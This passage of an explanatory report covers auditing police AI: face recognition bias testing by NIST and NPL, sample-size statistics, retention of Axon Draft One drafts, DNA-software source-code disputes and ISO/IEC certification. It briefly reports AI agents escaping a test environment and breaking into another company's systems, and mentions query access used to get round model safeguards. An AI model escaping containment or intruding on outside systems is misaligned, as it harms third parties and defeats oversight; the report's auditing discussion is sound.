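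Comparing false match rates between ethnic groups resembles the first experiment, because the auditor is again comparing averages of outputs. A police force that can't persuade a vendor to open its model could therefore still get a good answer by asking for more searches. But the first experiment assumed that the answers were genuine. An auditor who suspects that the vendor has supplied a specially tuned copy faces the same problem as in the second experiment, where final answers alone didn't help. Running the same photographs through the copy the police use might settle the matter without opening either copy.

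These results can guide audits of police technology, but they don't give exact trade-offs for it. The first two experiments used tiny models with five inputs and invented data, and none of the experiments involved face recognition. Goyal and colleagues also acknowledge that a cleverer method might get more from the same resources than their probes did.

### How many trials are enough

Face recognition errors are rare, so even an auditor who needs only outputs may need a lot of them. If a system wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 people in group A and 3 in 1,000 in group B, an auditor who tests 1,000 people from each group expects one false alert from group A and three from group B. With numbers that small, there is about a 22% chance that group B will show no more false alerts than group A and the auditor will miss the disparity.

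A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.001 and 0.003, an auditor needs about 7,800 people per group, who would trigger about 8 false alerts in one group and 23 in the other. Raising the chance of detection to 90% takes about 10,500 people per group. Larger gaps take far fewer trials, and a few hundred searches per group would be enough to detect one like the hundredfold gap NPL found between White and Asian subjects in the police database's algorithm.

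The formula assumes that every trial involves a different person. Sending the same volunteers past the camera repeatedly in a street test breaks this assumption, because false alerts tend to happen when somebody looks like a person on the watchlist, and a volunteer who does will look like that person on every pass. If each volunteer makes *m* passes and the correlation between one volunteer's results is *ρ*, the auditor has to multiply the required number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. The table shows the effect when each volunteer makes ten passes.

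| Correlation between one person's trials | Trials needed per group | Volunteers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (each pass is independent) | 7,800 | 780 |
| 0.1 | about 14,800 | about 1,480 |
| 0.5 | about 42,900 | about 4,290 |
| 1 (every pass gives the same result) | 78,000 | 7,800 |

At a correlation of 1, the nine extra passes add no information. An audit report that gives only the number of trials can therefore make a result look much more certain than it is. The watchlist raises a similar problem, because one image that resembles many people can cause a cluster of false alerts. Auditors can check for this by repeating the test with different watchlists.

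Auditors can manage these numbers with stored photographs, since software can search thousands of them quickly. But they then need a large, well-labelled set of faces and a vendor that allows that many queries.

### Secrets, contracts and police data

Vendors often refuse access because they say it would expose a trade secret, meaning information that gives a business an advantage because its competitors don't have it. While lobbying the European Union over its AI law in 2021, Google argued instead that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

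Even when a company lets auditors in, the contract can limit what they find. Developers of advanced AI can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication, according to Brundage and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues describe an example from 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

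Police forces also hold confidential data that auditors may need. A realistic test of face recognition needs custody photographs and a realistic watchlist, which contain personal data about people who never agreed to take part. One solution is to run the test on police premises and let the auditor take away only the scores and error counts. This protects the photographs, but the auditor still has to check that the force has not left out those that are hard to match.

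### Records that nobody kept

None of these arrangements helps if the evidence no longer exists, as can happen with AI-generated drafts of police reports. In its 2025 investigation of Axon's Draft One, EFF found that the first draft disappeared when the officer closed the browser window. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that the company did not store the draft "by design", because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors.

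Even counting AI-assisted reports could be difficult. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 in about four months, but only because staff could search for the sentence disclosing the use of AI at the end of each one. A police department in Frederick, Colorado, had the same difficulty as Lafayette, but Axon, the vendor, had better information about how officers were using the product and exported the list from its own internal records.

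EFF's finding about drafts was fair comment in 2025, but it can no longer be assumed to describe every agency's system. In a June 2025 description of a project to analyse officers' edits, Axon (2025) said that it compared each AI draft with the submitted report and did not remove the original content. According to another Axon document, original drafts remain in their source systems, while the company deletes its analysis copies within six hours. These accounts may differ from EFF's partly because Draft One works differently across Axon products. According to the May 2026 edition of Axon's user guide, an officer using Axon Records saves the draft to the cloud when inserting it into a report, whereas in Axon Evidence the working text exists only in the browser tab. The guide's retention report for original drafts implies that Draft One can now keep them.

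California's SB 524, now *Penal Code section 13663*, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which video and audio footage, if any, went into the report. The report itself must name the AI program and carry the officer's signed statement that the facts are correct. EFF, which supported the bill, had warned that it would bar police from using Draft One unless the product started keeping drafts.

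The original bill, introduced in the California Legislature (2025), would have required the software to keep every change and record who made it. A later California Legislature analysis of *SB 524* (2025) notes that amendments narrowed the audit trail. Under the final law, an auditor can compare the first draft with the finished report but may not be able to tell who made a particular edit. The law also doesn't require an agency to keep a second or third draft if the officer threw away the first and tried again.

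Draft One now prompts officers to add details by typing or speaking before it writes a draft. According to the user guide, Axon does not store those notes, although the audit trail shows that the officer added some. If the first draft contains a detail that is missing from the recording, an auditor may not be able to tell whether the officer added it or the AI made it up. California's law covers the footage but doesn't mention the notes.

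### Getting access without a court

The simplest way for auditors to get access is for a vendor to volunteer, as with NIST's tests, or to agree to a test by contract, as with NPL's. But the vendor may then be able to choose which version to submit.

The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.050* (2020) says that a public agency that deploys face recognition must require its vendor to provide an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send queries, or some other technical means of testing. Independent testers can use it to check for errors and for unfair differences between groups defined by characteristics such as race, skin tone, sex, age or disability. If they find a material unfair difference, the vendor has ninety days to develop and implement a plan to reduce it. Under *RCW 43.386.040* (2020), agencies must also test the software in operational conditions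 before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

This is a right to black-box testing, which suits the law's purpose fairly well, since differences in error rates show up in outputs. But the vendor chooses the technical means and doesn't have to disclose proprietary data or increase the risk of a cyberattack. The section doesn't name or fund a tester, and agencies have no duty to supply photographs, so someone has to find thousands of faces from each group. If the tester finds a problem, the vendor must receive the method and data in enough detail to reproduce the whole test. That is fair to the vendor, but it may mean handing over a private collection of faces. The vendor could also fix the errors on those images and little else, which is the kind of gaming Casper and colleagues warn about.

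Regulators can demand material that ordinary testers can't. The EU's AI Act gives authorities a right to documents and, under certain conditions, source code. Members of the public can use freedom of information laws, which usually give them access to existing records but no right to run tests. EFF publishes model requests for Draft One records and advises people to ask for weeks of reports rather than months, because large requests soon become expensive. EFF got its best evidence through records requests, including the emails between Axon and the police in Frederick. These requests only work if agencies have the records and can find them.

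Researchers can also test a product without permission, but Adan and colleagues note that they risk losing access or facing legal threats. These risks have led to calls for a "safe harbour", a guarantee that researchers who follow agreed rules will not be punished for testing. Brundage and colleagues support a narrow version for good-faith safety research and audits. It would cover only people who follow established good practice, and anyone harmed by careless testing would still have a remedy. A safe harbour would help only researchers who can already use a product. Most outsiders cannot use police software because it is rarely on open sale.

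### What DNA software cases found in the code

Defendants can sometimes get deeper access than any of these routes allows, because a court can order it. Two American disputes over DNA software show how. The software compares the suspect with a stranger at each of a set of DNA locations called loci, then multiplies the results to give a likelihood ratio. A higher ratio is stronger evidence against the suspect.

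New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed a program of this kind, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and the city's laboratory used it in thousands of prosecutions. The office resisted giving the defence the source code until a federal judge ordered it to. The news organisation ProPublica later obtained an order releasing the code more widely. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), reviewers found that FST dropped a locus from the calculation when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. It did so without alerting the user, and nothing in the publications or validation materials indicated that it was supposed to do this.

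Suppose three loci give ratios of 20, 10 and 0.1, which multiply to 20. The last ratio points away from the suspect. If the software drops that locus, the result is 200, and the evidence looks ten times as strong. Dropping a locus that pointed towards the suspect would make the evidence look weaker, but two computer scientists who advised the New Jersey court said that the function tended to favour the prosecution. The medical examiner's office announced that it would phase out FST, and a court overturned a prominent conviction because of the discoveries.

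FST had already been through several validation studies, in which scientists ran samples through the program and examined the results. The locus-dropping step may have been added after one of them. If so, that study tested a version the laboratory no longer used. Reviewers could spot the extra step by comparing the code with the published method, but a tester would have needed a sample that triggered it and a reason to think the result was wrong.

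*Pickett* began with a shooting in Jersey City in April 2017, when police officers saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Conventional analysis linked him to two samples from the mask, but other samples, including those from the guns, were too poor to analyze that way. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the revolver and the mask.

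New Jersey had not yet accepted TrueAllele as evidence, so the trial judge held a hearing on whether scientists in the relevant fields generally accepted it. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code before questioning Mark Perlin, the prosecution's expert and co-founder of Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele. Perlin argued that they didn't need it because the company had published its methods, let people test the program online and could point to 36 validation studies. Eighteen courts had already turned down similar requests.

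The trial judge refused too, but the appeal court reversed the decision in February 2021. It was not impressed by the number of studies, because only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and given professional guidance on the seventh. The court also thought that many of the earlier rulings relied on one another and on Perlin's testimony. None of the earlier courts had considered whether the code correctly implemented the published method.

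The court held that defendants facing novel DNA software of this kind can get the source code and development records, including bug reports and change logs, if they show a particular need. A judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's secrets, and anything unusual about the case. Pickett had met this test, largely through a detailed statement from Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had reviewed the code of two other DNA programs. The court had earlier refused to give another defendant the algorithms behind a bullet-imaging system because he had offered nothing so concrete. In *Pickett*, the court ruled on access and did not find that TrueAllele contained errors.

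### Does an auditor need to read the code?

The court treated a rival program, STRmix, as a second example of what code review can find. The advisers told the court that a coding mistake had affected 60 criminal cases, that new likelihood ratios were issued in 24 of them, and that these errors were found only when outsiders examined the code. But the court also accepted the State's point that ordinary testing had found STRmix's errors first, which makes STRmix a much weaker example than FST. STRmix (2021) responded that some of what the outside groups had told the court about its software was wrong.

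The court's better argument was that a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against, whereas a breathalyser reading can be checked against a blood sample. This is correct for a single ratio, but testers can still learn something from many of them. If the calculation is sound, at most one in 1,000 people who did not contribute to a sample should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. A laboratory can count how often that happens with people it knows were not contributors. The sample-size problem is harder for ratios in the millions or billions, because testing them this way would take an enormous number of comparisons. At that level, it becomes much more important to check that the program does the intended calculation.

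Code review can miss a bad scientific assumption if the code implements it correctly and the reviewer looks only for programming mistakes. It is also less suited to face recognition than to DNA software, because most of what a neural network has learned is in millions of numerical parameters that nobody can read like a set of instructions. A large black-box test would usually be a better use of an auditor's time for measuring a false match rate.

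### Secure rooms and protective orders

Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that a competitor could profit from TrueAllele's code, which is a reasonable worry. Some risk remains even if a vendor only lets an auditor query a system. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary query access to work out features of a model, extract its training data and get round its safeguards. Access to police technology can raise more specific concerns, such as exposing the location of ShotSpotter's sensors.

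The New Jersey court used a protective order, under which a judge limits who may see confidential material and can punish anyone who breaks the terms. American courts have long used such orders in commercial disputes between direct competitors. In Pickett's case, everyone agreed that some protection was necessary but disagreed over the terms.

Cybergenetics first offered to let a defence expert view the code at a time and place the company chose, under supervision and on video. The expert could take notes only by hand and would have to give them to the company afterwards. Any breach would bring an automatic $1 million penalty. The prosecution later dropped several conditions, including the surrender of notes, and offered a room in its own office. It kept the ban on copying and the $1 million liability, and wanted the defence to take out $3 million of insurance.

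Adams objected that he would not be able to run the code or email specialists in biology and statistics. He doubted that any expert would accept the financial risk. Perlin had said that, at ten lines an hour, someone would need about eight and a half years to read TrueAllele's 170,000 lines. Perlin meant this as a reason not to review the code, but the court took it as evidence that a supervised visit with pen and paper would achieve very little.

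The defence proposed to use a stand-alone computer supplied by Cybergenetics, with permission to run the necessary software and copy relevant lines into a sealed report. Nobody with a commercial interest in a competing product could take part, and anyone who deliberately broke the order could face civil or criminal penalties. The court considered these protections reasonable but left the final terms to the trial judge. It noted that a model order from a federal court in Northern California, which handles some of the country's most valuable patent cases, lets experts print parts of the code and sets no automatic fine.

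Auditors and vendors could use similar arrangements without going to court. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on a model through a controlled connection but can't copy its parameters. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They would let auditors publish a redacted report as long as the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator received the full one.

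Redaction is a particular problem for police technology because a protective order can let one defendant's expert examine the software thoroughly while keeping the findings from everyone else the police have used it on. The public could examine FST's code only after ProPublica went to court for it.

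## How a laboratory tests face recognition for error and bias

A laboratory measures how often face recognition is wrong by running searches to which it already knows the answers. It needs photographs of people whose identity is certain and a database to search. Easier photographs and smaller databases make an algorithm look more accurate, so international standards require the laboratory to describe its test as well as report the error rates.

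### What the standards require

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), Part 1 of the 19795 series, contains the general rules for testing any system that recognises people by their bodies or behaviour, including fingerprint readers. Part 1 describes technology, operational and scenario evaluations. In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use a complete system in a realistic mock-up. Part 2 covers methods for technology and scenario evaluations.

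Under Part 1, a laboratory must not test a system on people whose faces the developer used to build or tune it. It must set the grounds for excluding photographs beforehand and report how many it excluded. The test report must describe the algorithm, the participants and how the laboratory recruited them, the time between each person's photographs, and the thresholds. For a system that searches a database, the report must also give the number of images in the database and the rates of false matches and misses across the range of thresholds tested. Testers must estimate the uncertainty in their results, although the standard's list of what to report marks this as optional.

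Part 10 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024) covers differences in performance between demographic groups. The laboratory must write a plan that names the groups, the size of gap it wants to detect and the number of people it needs. The plan must also state the acceptable risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist or missing one that does. Testers should not guess a person's ethnicity or gender from the photograph under test, because a distorted photograph could affect both the group they assign and the search result.

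Part 10 leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap is acceptable. It also allows more than one way of expressing a gap. For example, if the false match rate is 1% for one group and 3% for another, the gap is two percentage points or a factor of three. ISO/IEC marked Part 10 for revision in January 2025, three months after publishing it. NPL's October 2025 reports for the Home Office cite Parts 1 and 2 but not Part 10.

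### NIST's continuing tests

Developers, most of them companies, send NIST prototypes of their algorithms as compiled libraries, according to NIST (2020). NIST can run these files but not read them. All the libraries must accept the same commands, so NIST can run every algorithm on the same photographs.

Rankings keep changing because developers keep submitting new versions. A new algorithm from Entrust came 178th in one category of NIST's January 2026 results, where its predecessor had come 289th, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. (FRTE, or Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, is the current name of the tests.) That category is for comparing two photographs, as a passport gate does. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had achieved top performance in NIST's latest test of database searches. A police force would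 still need to check whether the version it has is the one that was tested.

The hundredfold gaps between ethnic groups mentioned earlier come from the demographic volume of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019). The algorithms tested are now about seven years old, and developers have since submitted many replacements. But NIST's current results still include some large gaps, according to its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025.

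In its current demographic test, NIST searches a database of 727,975 border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people for matches to 858,098 higher-quality photographs from visa-style applications. It groups people by sex and by four regions of birth, using country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. Each algorithm has a single threshold for everyone, because a working system usually cannot adjust to the person in the photograph.

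For one algorithm, the false positive identification rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. Another algorithm's rates stayed within three times the figure for East European women. Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 East European women. If false matches mostly pair people from the same group, an East Asian woman has over three times as many chances of being falsely matched. Adjusting for this would still leave a roughly 60-fold gap. NIST warns that the rates do not apply to other databases.

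NIST summarises the differences among all eight groups with two measures, which it says Part 10 makes mandatory. The first is the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every group has the same error rate and rises towards 1 as the rates diverge.

False matches and misses tend to have different causes, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains. Algorithms often miss people because of poor photographs. A camera that under-exposes dark skin, or is not adjusted for short people, can cause more misses in one group. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, because the algorithm gives some pairs of different people high similarity scores. It may do this more often for one group if the developer trained it on too few faces from that group.

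### NPL's test of the police database's software

In October 2025 the National Physical Laboratory reported on Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, which British police use to search the Police National Database. It reused photographs from its earlier test of NeoFace, an algorithm made by NEC. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, explains how NPL collected them. The Cognitec test had five steps:

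1. NPL recruited 401 people aged 12 to 76 from acting agencies and the police cadets. By their own description, 98 were Asian, 111 Black, 168 White and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity.
2. Staff photographed them in the style of a custody photograph, and also with phones and ordinary cameras, indoors and outdoors. The participants took selfies as well. This produced 3,914 usable pictures.
3. The Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 real custody photographs of about 116,000 people, with roughly 30,000 photographs for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups. NPL added one custody-style photograph of each participant to complete the database.
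4. NPL searched the database for the other 3,513 pictures. The right person was there every time, so these "mated" searches measure the true positive identification rate (TPIR).
5. It then searched for all 3,914 pictures, leaving the participant's own photograph out of the database each time. Any match was therefore wrong, so these "non-mated" searches measure the FPIR.

For 28 pictures with odd results, staff marked the position of the eyes by hand and repeated the search. Police operators can do this too, so the step is realistic, but it gave extra help to searches that had visibly gone wrong.

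NPL tested whether a gap between groups was more than chance, using Welch's t-test for two groups and analysis of variance for three or more. Both produce a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the groups did not really differ. NPL called a gap statistically significant if p was below 0.05.

It then considered whether the system was "equitable". A system meets NPL's definition if any one of these is true:

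- its performance does not vary between groups;
- the variation is not statistically significant;
- the variation is inconsequential for the people concerned, at the settings the police would use.

### Why the threshold decides the verdict

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the mated searches. But it would also return somebody in every non-mated search, because it lists the closest faces however poor the match. Raising the threshold removes these false matches and, eventually, some correct ones.

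| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.9, no group had any false matches, so the software was equitable on that measure. At 0.85 there were some gaps between groups, but they were too small for NPL to call significant, so the software would still pass. At 0.8 the gap between White subjects and the other two groups was significant (p < 0.001). The software could then pass only if the gap were inconsequential, which is hard to argue when a false match can make somebody a potential suspect. The software is the same in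 all three cases, but the police choose the threshold, so they have a large say in whether their system counts as equitable.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software missed about 2% of Asian, 9% of White and 13% of Black subjects, and these gaps were also significant. The National Physical Laboratory reasons in a companion report, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), that a miss generally has little effect on the person in the photograph. But a miss can matter a great deal to the victim of a crime.

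Whether a laboratory reports the gap as a difference or a ratio also matters. As the threshold fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the difference in false match rates between Black and White subjects grew from about 5 to 39 percentage points, while the ratio fell from about 140 to 4. Someone who wanted to make the software look fair could quote the difference at 0.8 or the ratio at 0.7. The ratio of 140 is also very uncertain. The standard error of the White rate, a measure of its uncertainty, is as large as the rate itself, as happens when one person accounts for all of a group's false matches. One more false match among White subjects could have halved the ratio but would hardly have changed the difference in percentage points.

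In retrospective searches, the people at risk from a false match are those in the database, so NPL also worked out who would appear as the top candidate. It assumed a threshold of 0.7 and searches for people with the same mix of sex and ethnicity as recent arrests. Black women would then make up 9% of the top candidates in non-mated searches but only about 1% of the arrests, while White men would make up 29% of the top candidates and 69% of the arrests. The test database exaggerates this effect if, as seems likely, a real police database contains a much smaller share of Black women. The mix of searches also has a large influence, as 37% of the top candidates were Black women when NPL assumed equal numbers of searches for each group.

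### What a zero result can prove

At 0.9, none of the 3,914 non-mated searches returned a false match, but the true rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the searches are independent, the probability of seeing no false matches in *n* searches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

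ISO/IEC calls this the Rule of 3. With 3,914 searches, the bound is about 0.08%, or one false match in 1,300 searches.

But the searches were not independent, because each participant supplied about ten pictures. In the worst case, the extra pictures add no information, as with repeated passes in a street test. The test then has only 401 independent results, and the bound rises to about 0.75%, or one false match in 130 searches.

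The best figure is probably in between. At 0.8, where there were false matches to study, the standard error of the overall rate was 0.5 percentage points. That is about twice what 3,914 independent searches would give, and roughly what 1,000 would give. If false matches clustered to the same extent at 0.9, the bound would be about 0.3%. Nobody can check this, because there were no false matches at 0.9.

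The bounds for small groups are much looser. The test included 60 Black women, so if each counts as one result, finding no false matches among them rules out only rates above about 5%.

Database size also matters. The Police National Database has over 16.5 million records, about 90 times as many as the test database. Mansfield assumes that FPIR rises in proportion to the number of images as long as the rate stays low, although this is not true of every search method. On that assumption, even the most favourable bound of 0.08% would become about 7% for the full database. A perfect score on 180,000 images therefore does not rule out a fairly common problem on 16.5 million. Only a test on a much larger database could do that.

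### Photographs, participants and operators

The photographs were better than many that police have to work with. Staff generally retook pictures that were blurred or showed the person with shut eyes. Mansfield explains that the pictures had to be consistent across groups, because otherwise a gap in the results might have come from the photography rather than the algorithm. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, so the gaps NPL found are hard to attribute to the pictures. But the software would probably find fewer people in grainy CCTV stills, and the test can't show whether poor lighting causes more misses in one group than another.

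NPL also took all of each person's pictures within a day or two. Part 1 of the standard says that the interval between pictures should be similar to the one in real use, and a custody photograph may be years old by the time police search for the person again. Mansfield explains that the project was short and that it is hard to get the same participants back over a long period. Faces change with age, so the short interval too probably makes the measured TPIR higher than it would be in practice.

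Recruiting and photographing 401 people takes a lot of work, yet the group included only 51 Black men and 45 Asian men. NPL reached even these numbers only by concentrating on the three ethnic groups that appear most often in arrest records. It published no separate results for people of mixed or other ethnicity.

As in the Corsight test, no police operator took part. In real searches, more than one officer usually looks at the candidates before anyone acts on them. Mansfield says that involving an operator in every search was impractical with so many pictures, and that NPL wanted to assess the algorithm alone. The software's error rate therefore doesn't show whether officers would reject nearly all the false matches or would be worse at rejecting them for some groups than for others.

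### When "not significant" becomes "equitable"

NPL's Cognitec report contains 12 main comparisons between groups, and NPL did not adjust its 0.05 significance threshold for this. If no real differences existed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. NPL was cautious about using a stricter threshold because it would have made real differences easier to miss.

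The main findings would still be significant after a correction for multiple tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here 12, to give a limit of about 0.004. The differences in false matches between ethnic groups, and between Black women and Black men, both had p-values below 0.001. The overall difference between women and men had a p-value of 0.025 and would no longer be significant.

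A more serious problem is that NPL treats a system as equitable when the gaps between groups are not statistically significant. NPL had to allow for chance, since two groups will almost never get identical results. But a gap can fall short of significance because the system works equally well for both groups or because the test had too few people to detect a difference. Under NPL's rule, a laboratory that recruited fewer people would tend to find more systems equitable.

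In the 2023 test of live face recognition, NeoFace recognised Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time. The p-value was 0.051, just over the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and Mansfield concluded that the system was equitable across gender and ethnicity. Judging by the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 14 percentage points, so the test could not rule out that the system missed Black women far more often than other people.

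A better rule would pass a system only if the whole confidence interval for the gap fell below the largest gap the buyer will accept. Small tests produce wide intervals, so systems would often fail them, and the laboratory would have a reason to recruit more people. Part 10 allows for such a limit, but somebody has to choose it, and NPL's reports don't contain one.

### The same photographs with another algorithm

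NPL ran the same pictures through the Idemia algorithm that the Home Office intends to use in its new national service. In all 3,513 searches for a person who was in the database, the algorithm ranked that person first. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no false match scored more than 3,051, so any threshold between those scores gave no errors for any group. NPL judged the algorithm equitable within that range. These scores can't be compared with Cognitec's because each developer uses its own scale.

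It then lowered the threshold to see whether gaps would appear. The table compares the two algorithms at settings that produce fairly similar numbers of false matches overall.

| | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| TPIR, everyone | 99.0% | 100% |
| FPIR, everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| FPIR, White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| FPIR, Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| FPIR, Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| FPIR, Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

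Idemia's false matches are spread much more evenly than Cognitec's, and its software doesn't need a threshold this low to find everyone. At a still lower threshold of 2,010, its false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 9.1% for Black women, 3.6% for Black men and 3.2% for White women. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) did not find these differences significant (p = 0.068), but it compared all six groups at once, whereas in the Cognitec test it had compared women with men within each ethnic group.

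Comparing Black women directly with Black men, using the averages and standard errors in the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) report, would give a p-value of about 0.03, which is significant by NPL's usual limit. Testing all the groups together is a legitimate way to guard against chance findings, but comparing the number of significant differences in the two reports makes Idemia's advantage look larger than it is.

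The range of perfect thresholds might not hold for other pictures. NPL found it by examining the scores from this set, and a new set could include a face whose score falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The limits on what a zero result can prove also apply here, to both misses and false matches. NeoFace had also put the right person first every time in 2023. If three algorithms all do this in at least 99.9% of searches, the pictures are probably too easy to show which is best at finding people. Harder pictures, such as CCTV stills and old custody photographs, would be more useful to a police force choosing between the algorithms.

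## What certificates and management standards prove

A police force that can't run a test like NPL's may ask the vendor for a certificate instead. The best-known AI certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, so an auditor can award it without measuring any product's error rate.

### Who checks the checker

A standards body publishes requirements, a certification body checks an organisation or product against them, and an accreditation body checks the certification body. In Britain the accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under international agreements.

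The first step in accreditation is largely paperwork. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is the checklist that India's accreditation body uses. The certifier notes where its own procedures address each clause, and the assessors mark "yes" or "no". Accreditors also watch certifiers at work. During its 2025 pilot for AI management certificates, UKAS observed audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to approval and 12 more were in the queue.

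BSI is Britain's national standards body and also sells certification. In November 2025 it announced that it had become the first certifier UKAS accredited for this work (BSI, 2025). It already had Dutch accreditation, and it added American accreditation in March 2026 (BSI, 2026).

Accreditation is useful to buyers because almost anyone can offer to check AI. The UK government put the number of companies in the country's AI assurance market at over 524 in 2024, and independent third parties were a fairly small part of it. BSI has complained that many firms offering assurance are AI developers and that qualified auditors are scarce, according to National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst 'wild west' of unchecked providers*. BSI profits if buyers insist on accredited certifiers, but its complaint is fair. An unaccredited certifier may do good work, but the buyer has no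 independent confirmation of it.

### Management systems, products and laboratories

Three kinds of formal recognition are easy to confuse, because each involves an ISO/IEC number and a logo.

| What it covers | Standard | Evidence | Does anyone measure error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation's management of AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Interviews, observation and records | The organisation may; the auditor need not |
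| A product, process or service | The requirements chosen by the certification scheme; the certifier works to ISO/IEC 17065 | Whatever the scheme demands, such as tests, inspections or design reviews | Only if the scheme demands it |
| A laboratory's competence | ISO/IEC 17025 | Test methods, equipment, staff, records and comparisons with other laboratories | The laboratory does, for the tests it is accredited to perform |

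ISO/IEC 17065 sets rules for product certifiers but no requirements for the products, so a buyer has to find out which requirements a product met. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), allows a product certifier to use a management certificate as part of its evidence, to avoid repeating work. A product certificate might therefore be based partly on an audit of the company's procedures.

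A laboratory's accreditation covers particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to test cameras isn't necessarily accredited to measure bias in face recognition. Accreditation can also miss a fault in a method. New York State requires its public forensic laboratories to be accredited, but only a review of the source code revealed the step that dropped loci from New York City's DNA calculations.

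### How an auditor applies ISO/IEC 42001

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run some part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), sets requirements for AI management systems. They apply to organisations that use AI as well as those that make it, so a police force and its supplier could each seek a certificate. European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in March 2026, but it is not a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act.

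Suppose a police force wants a certificate covering its live face recognition. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. The force defines the scope, meaning the activities that the certificate will cover. The certifier must make sure that the scope includes all the significant processes and risks of the AI system.
2. The force sets its own objectives and its own criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks. It also assesses how the system could affect people and society.
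3. It writes a "statement of applicability", listing the controls it needs and justifying any it has left out. A control is a measure that changes a risk, such as a rule that two officers must compare the faces before a stop. The standard supplies a list, but the force can omit items or add its own.
4. In stage 1 of the audit, the certifier studies the documents and decides whether the force is ready. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* tells clients of that certification company to expect a visit of about two days, including a review with senior managers.
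5. In stage 2, the auditors check whether the force follows its own policies and whether they are working. They interview staff, watch them at work and examine a sample of records.
6. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The force must first correct any major failure to meet the requirements. For a minor one, an acceptable plan is enough.

The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each of the first two and a renewal audit in the third.

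One of the listed controls, A.6.2.4, deals with testing. According to *AI system verification and validation*, a guide from the compliance software company Cyberday, the organisation must document its test procedures and specify how and when to use them. The force might decide to test each new version on 500 photographs and reject any version with a false positive identification rate above 1 in 1,000. An auditor would ask for the procedure, pick some recent versions and look for their test results. If the force had skipped a test, it would have failed to meet the requirements.

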